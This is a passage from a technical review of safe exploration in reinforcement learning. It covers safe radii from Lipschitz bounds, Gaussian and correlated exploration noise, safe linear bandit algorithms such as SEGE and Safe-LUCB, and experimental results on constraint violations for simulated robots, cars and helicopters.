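The failure probabilities in formal guarantees add up in the same way. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee for a driving agent's next few steps, then extends it to longer periods by adding the failure probabilities of consecutive blocks, so the bound grows linearly with time. For example, if the risk is at most 1 per cent in each block of ten steps, the bound is 10 per cent after 100 steps and 100 per cent after 1,000, when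 it no longer guarantees anything. The true risk may be much lower than the bound.

Zimmer and colleagues divide the accepted risk among all the tests, so each test needs a wider margin. If errors are normally distributed, a total risk of 5 per cent requires a margin of 1.6 standard deviations for one test, but 3.9 for each of 1,000 tests. In the example with single measurements, a margin of 3.9 would allow only about 0.2 per cent of the actions that are safe by 1 unit. Planning a longer training run therefore leaves even fewer safe actions available at the start.

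### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A failure does the most damage when it happens early and the agent cannot recover. If the roof robot falls at step 100 of a 10,000-step run and nobody puts it back, it loses the remaining 99 per cent of the run and all the data it would have collected in that time.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most algorithms with formal regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, on the assumption that the agent can make up for any error later. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell in advance which is which, so it can't safely try an untested action even though that action may be the good one.

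Some definitions of regret don't count this damage. If the agent's reward is compared only with the best it could still achieve from its current state, an agent in Hell counts as successful because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. They prove that, under their assumptions, both the agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps.

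Shaik and Venkataraman tested how irreversible mistakes affect simulated agents that are never reset. In one task, a robot arm moves objects around a table and cannot retrieve any that fall off. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of evaluation runs that ended in a permanent failure rose from 10 to 95 per cent. The researchers then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in a permanent failure, so the rise came from irreversibility rather than task difficulty.

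The same happened in a navigation task where one region pulls the agent in more strongly than it can push back. Algorithms designed for safety also got stuck there. One agent that plans with a learned model eventually found a way to cross the region at high speed, but only after getting stuck during exploration.

Resets shorten the interruption after a failure but don't prevent the failure. To reduce the need for outside resets, *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to return the agent to its starting conditions, and the agent breaks off attempts that this policy may be unable to reverse. Some outside resets are still needed, because the second policy can miss a dangerous state early in training. The method treats a state as irreversible only after the agent has failed to return N times. A larger N means fewer outside resets but more episodes in which a stuck agent learns nothing.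 In the navigation task of Shaik and Venkataraman, agents using this method got stuck in almost every run at the hardest setting.

### When violations occur in experiments

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, to compare how far four safe learning algorithms exceeded the cost limit on average over all of training. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, all four satisfied the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier, and the fourth, FOCOPS, barely learned the task.

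P3O had the highest average learning efficiency of the algorithms compared, but also the most violations on almost every task. On the humanoid task, its average excess over the cost limit was larger than the limit itself. This fits the idea that faster exploration brings more violations, although the algorithms also differ in other ways.

All four algorithms violated the constraint noticeably on two navigation tasks, Point Push and Point Circle. Tomilin and colleagues explain that an agent must discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. On two other tasks, none of the algorithms ever exceeded the limit, and even an algorithm that ignored the constraint ended training within it. Inexperience alone therefore doesn't produce violations, at least when the highest-reward behaviour is also safe.

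Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023) look more closely at the start of learning in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*. Their safety experiments used three simulated tasks. In Safe Cartpole Swingup, a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted stretch of track. In Point-Circle, a point moves around a circle between two barriers, and in Point-Reach, a ball heads for a target while avoiding five obstacles. A violation reduces the reward by 1,000 points. The agent also has a guide, a scripted emergency procedure that pushes it away from danger.

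One design penalises the policy at each update for differing from the guide. In most tasks, most penalty settings led to violations at the start of learning. Increasing the penalty did not reliably prevent them. On the cart task, the agent respected the constraint with a penalty weight of 0.5, but not with 1, 2 or 5.

Two other designs kept the agent safe throughout learning. One hands control to the guide whenever the agent enters a zone near the danger. The other uses the guide's action in that zone plus a learned correction, which starts at zero and may grow during training up to a fixed maximum. This worked as long as the maximum was small enough. Both designs control the action from the first step, whereas a penalty only influences what the policy learns, so it offers little protection before the policy has learned anything.

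The safer designs also collected more reward during training. A score of 1 in the table means that an agent performed as well as the best agent's best result from start to finish:

| Design | Safe Cartpole Swingup | Point-Circle | Point-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 0.01 | 0.39 | −0.29 |
| Penalty for differing from the guide | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Guide takes over | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
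| Guide's action plus limited correction | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

These scores include deductions for violations, so they mix safety with skill. The designs also depend on someone knowing where the guide should take over. On the cart task, the permitted track extended 1.9 units from the centre, but the guide took over at 0.2 because Daoudi and colleagues found a later takeover led to violations.

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relaxes ATACOM, an existing safety layer, which is software that modifies each action before the robot carries it out. ATACOM slows all movement towards or away from a nearby limit. The relaxed version slows only movement towards the limit, so the robot can retreat freely. The paper tests it on simulated air hockey and on a drone that follows a target around an obstacle, with 15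 training runs per method.

The robot learned faster with the relaxed layer than with the original, and violations were generally lower or about the same, except during the first training epochs. Magliano and colleagues attribute this exception to the robot's greater freedom of movement at that stage. Later, the same freedom helped the robot learn to leave unsafe areas. Violations were close to zero with both layers, so the early difference was small in absolute terms.

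In another experiment, the agent had to learn the constraint from data. The usual procedure began with a warm-up phase without constraints. A version without this phase learned faster and violated the constraint less. The researchers credit most of the safety gain to the shorter period of unconstrained exploration, but in that version they had also fixed the safety threshold and simplified what the agent had to learn, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up.

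### When early penalties make an agent too timid

Punishing early failures heavily can cause the opposite problem, too little exploration. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) links this to primacy bias, the tendency of a learning agent to give its first experiences too much weight. After a few severe penalties, the agent overestimates the danger everywhere and stops exploring, so the overestimate persists.

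An experiment in a small grid world demonstrates this. The agent must cross an island to reach a goal, and stepping into the water brings a penalty and ends the episode. A standard agent learned to assign low values to all states, even those away from the water. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps. An agent given each square's distance from the water kept exploring and learned to reach the goal.

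A strict cost limit had a similar effect on a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen without dropping it. Mani and colleagues trained it with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that tries to stay within the limit at every update. Lower limits led to fewer drops but worse performance. At a limit of 0.01, equivalent to one drop in 100 episodes, the hand learned not to move at all.

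Their remedy is a neural network that learns, from the agent's own recent experience, how many steps typically separate each state from an unsafe one. The agent receives this prediction as part of its observation of the state, which helps it tell dangerous states from harmless ones. With a cost limit of 0.1, the addition reduced drops and improved performance for all four algorithms in the main comparison on the hand task:

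| Algorithm | Drops during training, without → with prediction | Final reward, without → with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 → 4,797 | 4,154 → 7,176 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 → 5,311 | 4,809 → 5,963 |
| SauteRL | 9,100 → 6,316 | 3,831 → 4,094 |
| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | 7,893 → 8,800 |

With the prediction, CPO dropped the pen 28 per cent less often and earned 73 per cent more reward. In a driving simulator, the prediction raised CPO's success rate from 9 to 47 per cent and reduced its total collision cost from 2,715 to 1,997. These figures are averages of five runs, and some rewards varied so much between runs that the smaller improvements are uncertain. The agents still dropped the pen thousands of times, which would be unacceptable on an expensive machine.

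The comparison shows that safety and performance need not conflict. An agent that cannot tell what is dangerous may avoid useful actions and still fail often. Some researchers even argue that taking risks early can reduce total violations.

Resetting an overly cautious agent's learning is a riskier way to correct its caution. Earlier research had proposed resets to overcome primacy bias, but when Mani and colleagues tried this in the island environment, the agent failed significantly more often during training and its performance did not improve significantly.

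## How far from a known safe action can an agent move?

If an agent knows one safe action and how fast the cost can rise around it, it can calculate a safe radius, the distance within which every action is safe. Agents that explore by adding random noise to an action usually ignore this distance. The noise then causes few violations only if the original action's cost is far enough below the safety limit, and the action with the highest reward often has a cost right at the limit.

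### The safe radius

Let c(a) be the cost of action a, and suppose the cost changes by at most L per unit of action. For a known safe action a₀ and any other action a,

c(a) ≤ c(a₀) + L·|a − a₀|.

The right-hand side stays within the limit as long as the distance |a − a₀| is at most

r = (limit − c(a₀)) / L.

The numerator is the slack of a₀. With a limit of 1, a cost of 0.7 and L = 2, the safe radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15. The formula assumes that the cost rises at the maximum rate in every direction, so some actions further away are probably safe too, but the agent can't tell which.

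Uncertainty about the cost of a₀ reduces the radius. If the estimate of that cost is accurate only to within 0.2, the true cost could be as high as 0.9, and r falls to 0.1/2 = 0.05.

The LoSBO algorithm described earlier uses this rule to certify actions. Fiedler and colleagues point out that, at the edge of the radius, an action whose true cost is just below the limit can produce a measurement above it, and this false alarm may trigger an expensive emergency stop. They therefore double the noise allowance in their experiments. In the example above, the doubled allowance of 0.4 would exceed the slack of 0.3, so the agent could not move at all.

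The calculation also needs a safe action to start from. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* therefore assumes a set of safe starting states as well as a known L.

A moving robot must also be safe between its measured positions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies the same bound to the path between two states. If the states are a distance D apart and both are at the limit, the midpoint is D/2 from each, so its cost can exceed the limit by up to L·D/2. Longer steps therefore require both states to be further below the limit. When the agent gets stuck, the method can reduce the number of standard deviations in its safety margin.

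### What happens if L is too low

Suppose the agent in the first example believes that L is 1 when it is 2. It calculates a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.15, and the cost at the edge could be 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.3, well above the limit. The agent may get no warning, because the cost can be nearly flat around a₀ and steep further out. If the agent instead believes that L is 4, it calculates a radius of 0.075, so it explores more slowly but remains safe.

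Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, had to choose L for a real car. They tuned the controller that steers an Opel Astra around a test track, scaling each setting from 0 to 1. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. It also had to keep its turning rate below 0.2 radians per second after a simulated sideways disturbance of 1 metre.

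They chose L from expert knowledge and simulations. They set L for the distance from the path to 4 metres per unit when tuning one setting and 10 when tuning three. If a setting keeps the car within 1 metre of its path, these values give safe radii of 0.25 and 0.1, ignoring noise.

The car broke neither limit in 15 tests with one setting and 13 with three. Its tracking score improved by 70 per cent in the first experiment and by a further 28 per cent in the second. The chosen values of L caused no violation at the settings tried, but they may not have been high enough everywhere. A communication fault gave the algorithm some false measurements. The safety proof requires every measurement error to be within a known bound, so it may not have applied throughout.

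### Random noise around a safe action

An agent can add Gaussian noise to its preferred action without knowing the value of L. Whether this is safer than sampling widely depends on where the preferred action lies.

Suppose actions range from 0 to 1 and are safe up to 0.6, but the agent's estimated safe set extends to 0.75. If the agent samples uniformly from that set, it chooses an unsafe action 20 per cent of the time (0.15/0.75).

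If it instead adds noise to a fixed action, it violates the constraint whenever the noise exceeds the distance from that action to 0.6. Around 0.4, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 must be more than two standard deviations above its mean, which happens 2.3 per cent of the time. The table gives the violation rate for other centres and amounts of noise, assuming that the agent does not check the noisy action against its estimated safe set:

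| Centre of the noise | Standard deviation 0.05 | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.58 | 34% | 42% | 46% |
| 0.75 | 99.9% | 93% | 77% |

All three amounts of noise cause fewer violations than uniform sampling when the noise is centred on 0.4, but even the smallest amount causes more, at 34 per cent, when it is centred on 0.58. In this example, noise causes fewer violations than uniform sampling only if its centre is at least 0.84 standard deviations below 0.6.

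In the last row, reward rises with the action and the agent trusts its estimate, so it chooses 0.75, the highest action it estimates to be safe, and adds noise to that. Small noise is worse than large noise here because it keeps the agent in the unsafe region.

Rejecting noisy actions outside the estimated safe set does little to reduce violations. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 around an action of 0.4, it lowers the violation rate from 16 to about 13 per cent. For a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.58, the rate stays at 34 per cent, because almost all the violations lie between 0.6 and 0.75, which the estimate wrongly classes as safe.

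Even a rate of 2.3 per cent gives the agent a 90 per cent chance of at least one violation in 100 actions.

Local noise therefore helps only when the action at its centre leaves some margin before the safety limit. If the reward keeps rising up to the limit, the best permitted action leaves no margin. For the roof robot, the fastest permitted speed in the bend is the one at which it slides exactly 20 centimetres, so noise around that speed would cause a violation about half the time. In the one-setting experiment of Menn and colleagues, the best setting was close to the boundary of the safe set. The best action does leave a margin if the reward peaks before the limit, for example when going near the ledge earns the robot no extra reward.

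An agent can leave a safety margin by moving the centre of the noise away from the limit, but this reduces its reward. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the centre must be at about 0.48 to keep the violation rate at 1 per cent. If reward is proportional to the action, the agent earns about a fifth less than it would at 0.6.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, Zanon and Gros (2019) explore by randomizing the planning objective instead of adding noise to the chosen action. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their controller picks a random target action and adds to the objective a penalty for the chosen action's distance from that target. It then solves the planning problem under all the safety constraints, so the chosen action varies but always satisfies the constraints according to the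 controller's model.

Zanon and Gros point out that the model can still be wrong, because a finite amount of data cannot guarantee that a bounded set contains every future outcome unless the designer makes further assumptions. They show that the probability of ever violating a constraint is at most 1 − η, where η is the probability, given the data, that the model allows for every disturbance that can occur. The first of their two simulations ran without exploration, so it doesn't test this part of the method.

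### Noise in many dimensions

A robot with 17 motors needs 17 numbers for each action. If the agent adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number, the expected squared length of the noise vector is 17 × 0.1², so its typical length is 0.1 × √17, or about 0.41.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension stays within a safe radius of 0.15 87 per cent of the time in one dimension, but less than once in 100,000 tries in 17 dimensions. For the noise in 17 dimensions to have a typical length of 0.1, the standard deviation per motor would have to fall to about 0.024.

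Leaving the safe radius does not always cause a violation. If only one direction is dangerous, the noise in the other 16 is harmless, so the violation rate is the same as in one dimension. But if every motor has its own limit 0.2 above its current value, noise of 0.1 breaks any given limit 2.3 per cent of the time, and it breaks at least one of the 17 limits 32 per cent of the time.

### Noise that drifts

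Small random movements can also add up. Suppose the roof robot drives parallel to the ledge, 30 centimetres from it, and noise shifts it sideways at each step with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The robot does not correct its course. If the shifts are independent, they partly cancel, and the robot typically drifts 10 centimetres in 100 steps. The chance that it ends up beyond the ledge is about 0.1 per cent.

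If each shift instead has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, the typical drift is 41 centimetres and the chance is 23 per cent, even though the individual shifts are no larger. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise is correlated in this way.

*Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same effect, which is a hazard near a ledge, as an advantage for learning. When the effects of actions add up, independent noise tends to undo earlier progress, while correlated noise takes the agent to more states. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) likewise explains that a random walk driven by more strongly correlated noise changes direction less often and explores more widely.

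Exploration noise can also have intermediate degrees of correlation over time. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks noise by a parameter β, which is 0 for independent noise, 1 for pink noise and about 2 for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise. It cites earlier research in which values of 0.5 or 1 gave the best performance, depending on the type of algorithm. Those values need not be the safest, because that research was about performance.

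A safe radius calculated from an action's immediate cost doesn't prevent drift, because a robot can leave the roof through many steps that each look safe. Menn and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the controller's settings for a whole lap and measuring the largest deviation during that lap, so the cost of those settings includes any drift that builds up.

### Mixing a safe action with a random one

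Some bandit algorithms choose the amount of randomness so that it stays within the available slack. In each round of a bandit problem, the agent chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. There are no states, and the choice does not affect later rounds, so drift cannot occur. In a linear bandit, the expected reward is θᵀx, where the vector x describes the action and the vector θ is unknown.

Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require the expected reward to stay above a floor b in every round. The agent starts with a baseline action whose expected reward is at least b₀, which is higher than b. The difference b₀ − b is the slack, which they call an exploration budget. Their algorithm, Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation (SEGE), explores with the mixture

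x = (1 − ρ)·x_safe + ρ·u.

Here x_safe is initially the baseline action, u is a random action from the edge of the set of allowed actions, and ρ is the weight of the random action. The set of allowed actions is an ellipsoid. The mixture is safe if ρ is below 1 and

ρ < (b₀ − b) / (S·D),

where D is the largest diameter of the ellipsoid and S is a known upper limit on the length of θ. The mixture is at most ρD away from x_safe, and the expected reward falls by at most S per unit of distance, so the total fall is less than b₀ − b. S does the same job here as L in the safe radius.

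In the simulation, the allowed actions formed a disc with a diameter of 2, S was 1, b₀ was 2.24 and b was 1.792. The limit on ρ was therefore 0.448/2 = 0.224. The worst allowed action had an expected reward of 0.4, but mixing it with the baseline at that limit gives 0.776 × 2.24 + 0.224 × 0.4, or about 1.83, which is above the floor of 1.792. If the designer had wrongly set S to 0.5, the limit on ρ would have doubled, and the expected reward of the mixture could have been as low as 1.42.

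As data accumulate, SEGE replaces the baseline in the mixture with the action that has the highest lower confidence bound on its reward, provided that this bound is at least b₀. It also starts to play the greedy action, which has the highest estimated reward, but only if that action's lower bound is at least b and the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI is at least a constant times √t in round t. This eigenvalue measures how much data the agent has on the least explored direction, so the second condition ensures that the agent has enough data on every direction.

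Khezeli and Bitar prove that the expected regret after T rounds is at most C·√T·log T, where C is a constant. In their simulation, an agent that always played the baseline would lose 0.16 units of reward per round compared with the best action, so its regret would grow in proportion to T.

Khezeli and Bitar compared SEGE with CLUCB, an algorithm that keeps only the cumulative reward above a fraction of what the baseline would have earned. SEGE stayed above the per-round floor in all 250 runs. CLUCB fell below it early in learning, although its regret grew more slowly at first.

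Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, develop a version that relies less on the baseline. The expected reward in each round must be at least 1 − α times that of the baseline action x_b. When the agent does not yet have enough data, it plays

x = (1 − ρ)·x_b + ρζ,

where ζ is a random vector of length 1. If the baseline's expected reward is between r_l and r_h, the mixture is safe for

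ρ < α·r_l / (S + r_h).

If the baseline earns r_b, a mixture with weight ρ on the random vector earns at least r_b − ρ(r_b + S), because the random vector can lose at most S. This is above the floor of (1 − α)·r_b if ρ(r_b + S) is less than α·r_b, which the condition guarantees. For a baseline reward of 0.5, S = 1 and α = 0.2, ρ must be below about 0.067. At that limit, the worst possible random vector would reduce the reward to the floor of 0.4.

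Once it has enough data, the algorithm uses Thompson sampling. It draws a random value of θ near its current estimate and plays the action in its estimated safe set that would be best for that value. With high probability, its regret grows no faster than √T·(log T)^1.5. This is slightly worse than the SEGE bound, but the number of rounds in which the algorithm needs the baseline mixture grows only as log T, compared with a bound that grows as √T for SEGE.

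A small α makes the learning phase much longer. The bound on the number of mixed actions is proportional to 1/α⁴, so halving α multiplies the bound by 16. The true number may be lower, but Moradipari and colleagues also found higher regret for smaller α in their simulations.

Because ζ always has length 1, adding motors doesn't move the mixture further from the baseline, as it would with Gaussian noise that has a fixed standard deviation per motor. But with more motors, the agent learns less about each one, because if ζ is equally likely to point in any direction, its variance along each of d dimensions is only 1/d.

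In both algorithms the best action always has slack, because it earns at least as much as the baseline, whose reward is above the floor. Moradipari and colleagues also consider a constraint that depends on a separate unknown vector, and they assume that the best action does at least as well on this constraint as the baseline, so it has slack again. That assumption fails if the agent must do worse on the constraint than the baseline to earn more reward, as the roof robot does when it takes the bend faster.

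### Other uses of mixing

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) applies the idea to networks of agents that share what they learn with their neighbours, and shows that the per-round constraint adds only lower-order terms to the regret. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends ideas from safe linear bandits to problems with states. It assumes that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy, one that satisfies the safety constraint with slack.

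The agent may not know how much slack its safe action has. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026), which covers a quantum version of the problem, uses a warm-up to handle this. The agent repeats the safe action until its lower estimate of the slack is at least three times its remaining uncertainty about that action, before it starts mixing.

If the agent has a finite list of actions, such as a choice between medical treatments, it cannot blend two of them and has to choose between them at random, with set probabilities. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) calls exploration through such safe mixtures a standard technique. Suppose the safe treatment has a cost of 0.2, an untested one could cost up to 1, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.4. The agent can then choose the untested treatment a quarter of the time,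 since 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4. Each time it does, the patient may still bear the full cost of 1, so this method is unsuitable where a single bad action causes a failure.

### Sampling inside a small certified set

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) presents Safe-LUCB, an algorithm for constraints that can conflict with the agent's goal. The agent tries to minimise the expected loss μᵀx of its action x, and must keep μᵀBx at or below a positive limit c in every round. It knows the matrix B but not μ. The agent observes only the noisy loss, but can also use it to learn about the constraint because both depend on μ.

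At the start the agent knows only that the length of μ is at most S. It follows that μᵀBx is at most S times the length of Bx, so every allowed action with

‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S

is safe. This is a safe radius around the zero action, which has a constraint cost of 0 and therefore a slack of c. If c is 1, S is 2 and B leaves actions unchanged, the agent can use every allowed action within 0.5 of zero.

In the first phase, Safe-LUCB samples uniformly at random inside this set. In the earlier example, uniform sampling caused violations 20 per cent of the time because the estimated safe set was wrong. Here it causes no violations as long as S is correct. *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (2025) keeps this first phase in an algorithm that chooses actions for several users.

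In the second phase, the agent builds a confidence region for μ from the data. As in the linear method described earlier, it judges each action's safety by the worst μ in the region. Among the actions that pass, it plays the one with the lowest loss under the most favourable μ. The estimated safe set grows as the region shrinks.

How much random sampling the agent needs depends on the slack of the best safe action, which the paper calls the safety gap Δ. If Δ is positive and known, an initial random-sampling phase whose length grows as log T is enough to bring the best action into the estimated safe set with high probability. The required length is also roughly proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap makes the phase about four times as long. With a phase of this length, regret grows roughly as √T.

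If Δ is zero, the best action lies exactly on the limit, and the agent may never be able to certify it. The first phase then has to grow roughly as T^(2/3), and so does the regret bound. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 rounds multiplies √T by 10 but T^(2/3) by about 22. When the best action has no slack, noise around it causes violations. Safe-LUCB avoids them but learns more slowly.

An agent that doesn't know Δ could assume it is zero, but it might then spend far too long on random sampling. A variant called GSLUCB instead calculates a lower confidence bound on Δ during the first phase and stops random sampling once the phase is as long as that bound requires. In a simulation where Δ was positive, GSLUCB had lower regret than Safe-LUCB run without knowledge of Δ, but the paper gives no separate regret proof for GSLUCB.

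The 2019 paper left open whether the T^(2/3) bound could be improved. Moradipari and colleagues later modified one of their algorithms for this type of constraint and reported a regret bound of order √T·log T.

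## Does adding noise to the current best action reduce violations?

In most experiments, smaller noise causes fewer failures if the agent starts from a safe policy and something brings it back when it strays. There is much less evidence that adding noise to the current best action is safer than sampling actions uniformly, because researchers have mostly compared different amounts of noise with each other. The agent also learns very little when the noise is very small.

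### Adding noise to a copied policy

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) tested an early method based on local noise, called Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL). PI-SRL needs a baseline policy that is safe but far from optimal, such as a hand-written controller.

The agent first copies the baseline policy by storing cases, each pairing a state with the action the baseline chose there. In a new state, the agent looks up the nearest stored state. If the distance between them is below a threshold θ, the new state counts as known and the agent repeats the stored action. Otherwise the state is unknown, so the baseline policy acts and the agent stores a new case.

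García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states in a run of the baseline policy. If θ is too large, the agent treats unfamiliar states as known and may repeat an action that is dangerous there. Switching to the baseline also matters while the agent is copying it. In a helicopter simulation, an agent that stored all 600,000 cases from 100 baseline episodes kept crashing because its small copying errors added up until the helicopter was in states unlike any the agent had stored.

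The agent then explores by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action in known states. In unknown states, it follows the baseline policy until it returns to a known one.

The agent learns only from episodes whose total reward is within about 5 per cent of the best so far. In those episodes, it replaces a stored action with the noisy one if

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

is positive. Here r is the reward for the step, V is the estimated future reward from a state, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means that the noisy action turned out better than expected. The agent also stores the unknown states it passed through in these episodes, so the known region can grow.

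### More noise, more failures

In one of the four test tasks, a simulated car had to park in a garage without hitting a wall or an obstacle. The car moved at constant speed, so the agent chose only the steering, on a scale from −1 to 1. García and Fernández averaged the results over 10 runs of 500 trials each. With noise of 0.0009, the agent had no collisions but improved only slightly on the copied policy. With noise of 0.09, it earned the most reward but averaged 78.8 collisions per run, or about 16 per cent of trials. With noise of 0.9, it had far more collisions and earned less reward.

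Two harder tasks gave similar results. In one, a helicopter had to hover near a fixed point in the wind. In the other, the agent ran a simulated company by setting ten quantities, including prices and advertising, and failed if the company went bankrupt. The noise is in different units in each task, so its size can't be compared between rows:

| Task | Episodes per run | Noise with no failures | Noise with the highest reward | Noise with more failures and no extra reward |
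|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 500 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Helicopter | 5,000 | 0.0009 | 0.009 | above 0.009 |
| Business | 100 | 9 | 90 | 900 |

The noise level that produced the most reward was 10 to 100 times larger than a level that caused no failures. In the helicopter task, where all rewards are negative, the agent lost more than twice as much reward at the safe level of 0.0009 as at 0.009.

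García and Fernández recommend starting with very little noise and increasing it until the policy is good enough or damage is high. On a real machine, a user following this advice may find the upper limit on noise only by causing damage.

### When the same noise becomes more or less dangerous

In the fourth task, a cart had to balance a pole. The agent failed if the pole tilted by more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track. With noise of 0.00009, the level that earned the most reward, the agent failed 126 times in the first 4,000 trials and 117 times in the next 8,000. The failure rate fell by more than half, although the noise stayed the same.

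At the start, some known states were so close to failure that even a slight change to an action could cause it. But the reward was highest with the pole upright and the cart in the centre, so learning moved the known region away from the limits. The same noise then had to push the cart further to cause a failure.

The car's baseline policy took a long way round the obstacle. With noise of 0.09, the agent first found a shorter but riskier path that passed closer to the obstacle, and later an even shorter path on the other side. The 78.8 collisions therefore reflect both the noise itself and the routes it helped the agent discover.

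In the helicopter task, the known states were already far from the crash limits when training began, and the crashes came later. Local noise therefore doesn't always cause most of its failures early in training.

### Did small noise keep PI-SRL safe?

In the study, local noise alone was not enough to keep an agent safe. The results can't show that it is safer than wide sampling, because none of the agents explored uniformly.

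One of the rival methods also added Gaussian noise to the current action and started from the same copied policy. It was an adapted version of a method that Geibel and Wysotzki published in 2005. The agent estimates the probability ρ of ending in failure and favours actions with a high value of

ξV − ρ,

where ξ sets how much reward counts compared with risk. In the parking task, the agent kept crashing into the wall when ξ was 1, the setting that put the most weight on reward. In the helicopter task, it crashed more often than PI-SRL at every setting of ξ.

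This method has no baseline policy to take over in unknown states, and it must fail repeatedly before it can estimate ρ. With low values of ξ, the helicopter agent began to avoid risky actions only after about 3,000 of its 5,000 episodes. The business task produced too few bankruptcies for the agent to learn ρ. The two methods also update their policies differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of PI-SRL's advantage came from its baseline policy.

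In another experiment, García and Fernández set the exploration noise to zero and raised the simulated car's steering noise, which the agent could not control, from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3. The car collided repeatedly. With still more steering noise, it collided in every episode.

Steering noise and exploration noise both affect where the car goes. If they are independent, their combined standard deviation in the original task is √(0.1² + σ²), where σ is the exploration noise. This is 0.100 for σ = 0.0009, 0.135 for σ = 0.09 and 0.906 for σ = 0.9. The smallest exploration noise therefore hardly changed the car's movements, which helps to explain why it caused no collisions. The car with steering noise of 0.3 and no exploration noise deviated more than the one that explored with noise of 0.09.

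The starting policy matters too. García and Fernández repeated the helicopter experiment with noise of 0.009 and worse starting policies. When the starting policy crashed occasionally, the agent crashed more often during learning than with a safe start, but it still found a near-optimal policy. When the starting policy crashed in almost every episode, the agent crashed many times and got stuck at a mediocre policy. In both cases, crashes became less frequent as learning continued.

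### Noise that also affects the backup policy

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots with a backup policy prepared in advance. It takes over whenever the robot's height or tilt is too far from its normal upright position, and is meant to bring the robot back. The robots learn with a modified version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which draws each action from a normal distribution around the learned policy's current best action.

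Standard PPO is therefore a form of local exploration, but it starts without a safe policy and has no mechanism to prevent falls. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, it caused an average of 3,899 falls over training, compared with 15 for SafeExplorer. The averages were 37,600 and 866 on Ant, which has four legs, and 17,458 and 830 on a model of the Go1, a commercial four-legged robot.

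The researchers then tested how extra Gaussian noise affected SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, with ten training runs at each level:

| Added noise | Falls during training (mean ± standard deviation) | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 ± 211 | 4,609 |
| 0.05 | 182 ± 267 | 4,212 |
| 0.10 | 388 ± 329 | 2,813 |
| 0.20 | 1,659 ± 1,807 | 1,863 |

The first row has more falls than the 15 in the main experiment because the robot could move further from upright before the backup policy took over.

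Falls increased with noise, but results varied so much between runs that only the largest increase stands out. The increase from 164 to 388 falls is about 1.8 standard errors and could be due to chance, while the increase from 164 to 1,659 is about 2.6 standard errors.

The first row still includes some exploration, because PPO's own randomness remained. The extra noise also disturbed the backup policy's actions, and Daneshmand and colleagues report that SafeExplorer collapsed when the noise was about as large as those actions. Some of the additional falls may therefore have happened because the backup policy failed to prevent them, not because exploration was riskier. An experiment that left the backup policy's actions undisturbed could separate these two causes.

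In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) varied the maximum distance that a simulated agent could move in one action as it steered around obstacles, testing 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. They expected larger actions to be riskier, but the ratio of successes to collisions was best at 3 units. This ratio doesn't show whether smaller actions caused fewer collisions, because 60 successes with two collisions give the same ratio as 30 successes with one. They also tested three noise levels, but that noise represented disturbances from the environment, not exploration.

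### Letting the robot stray further over time

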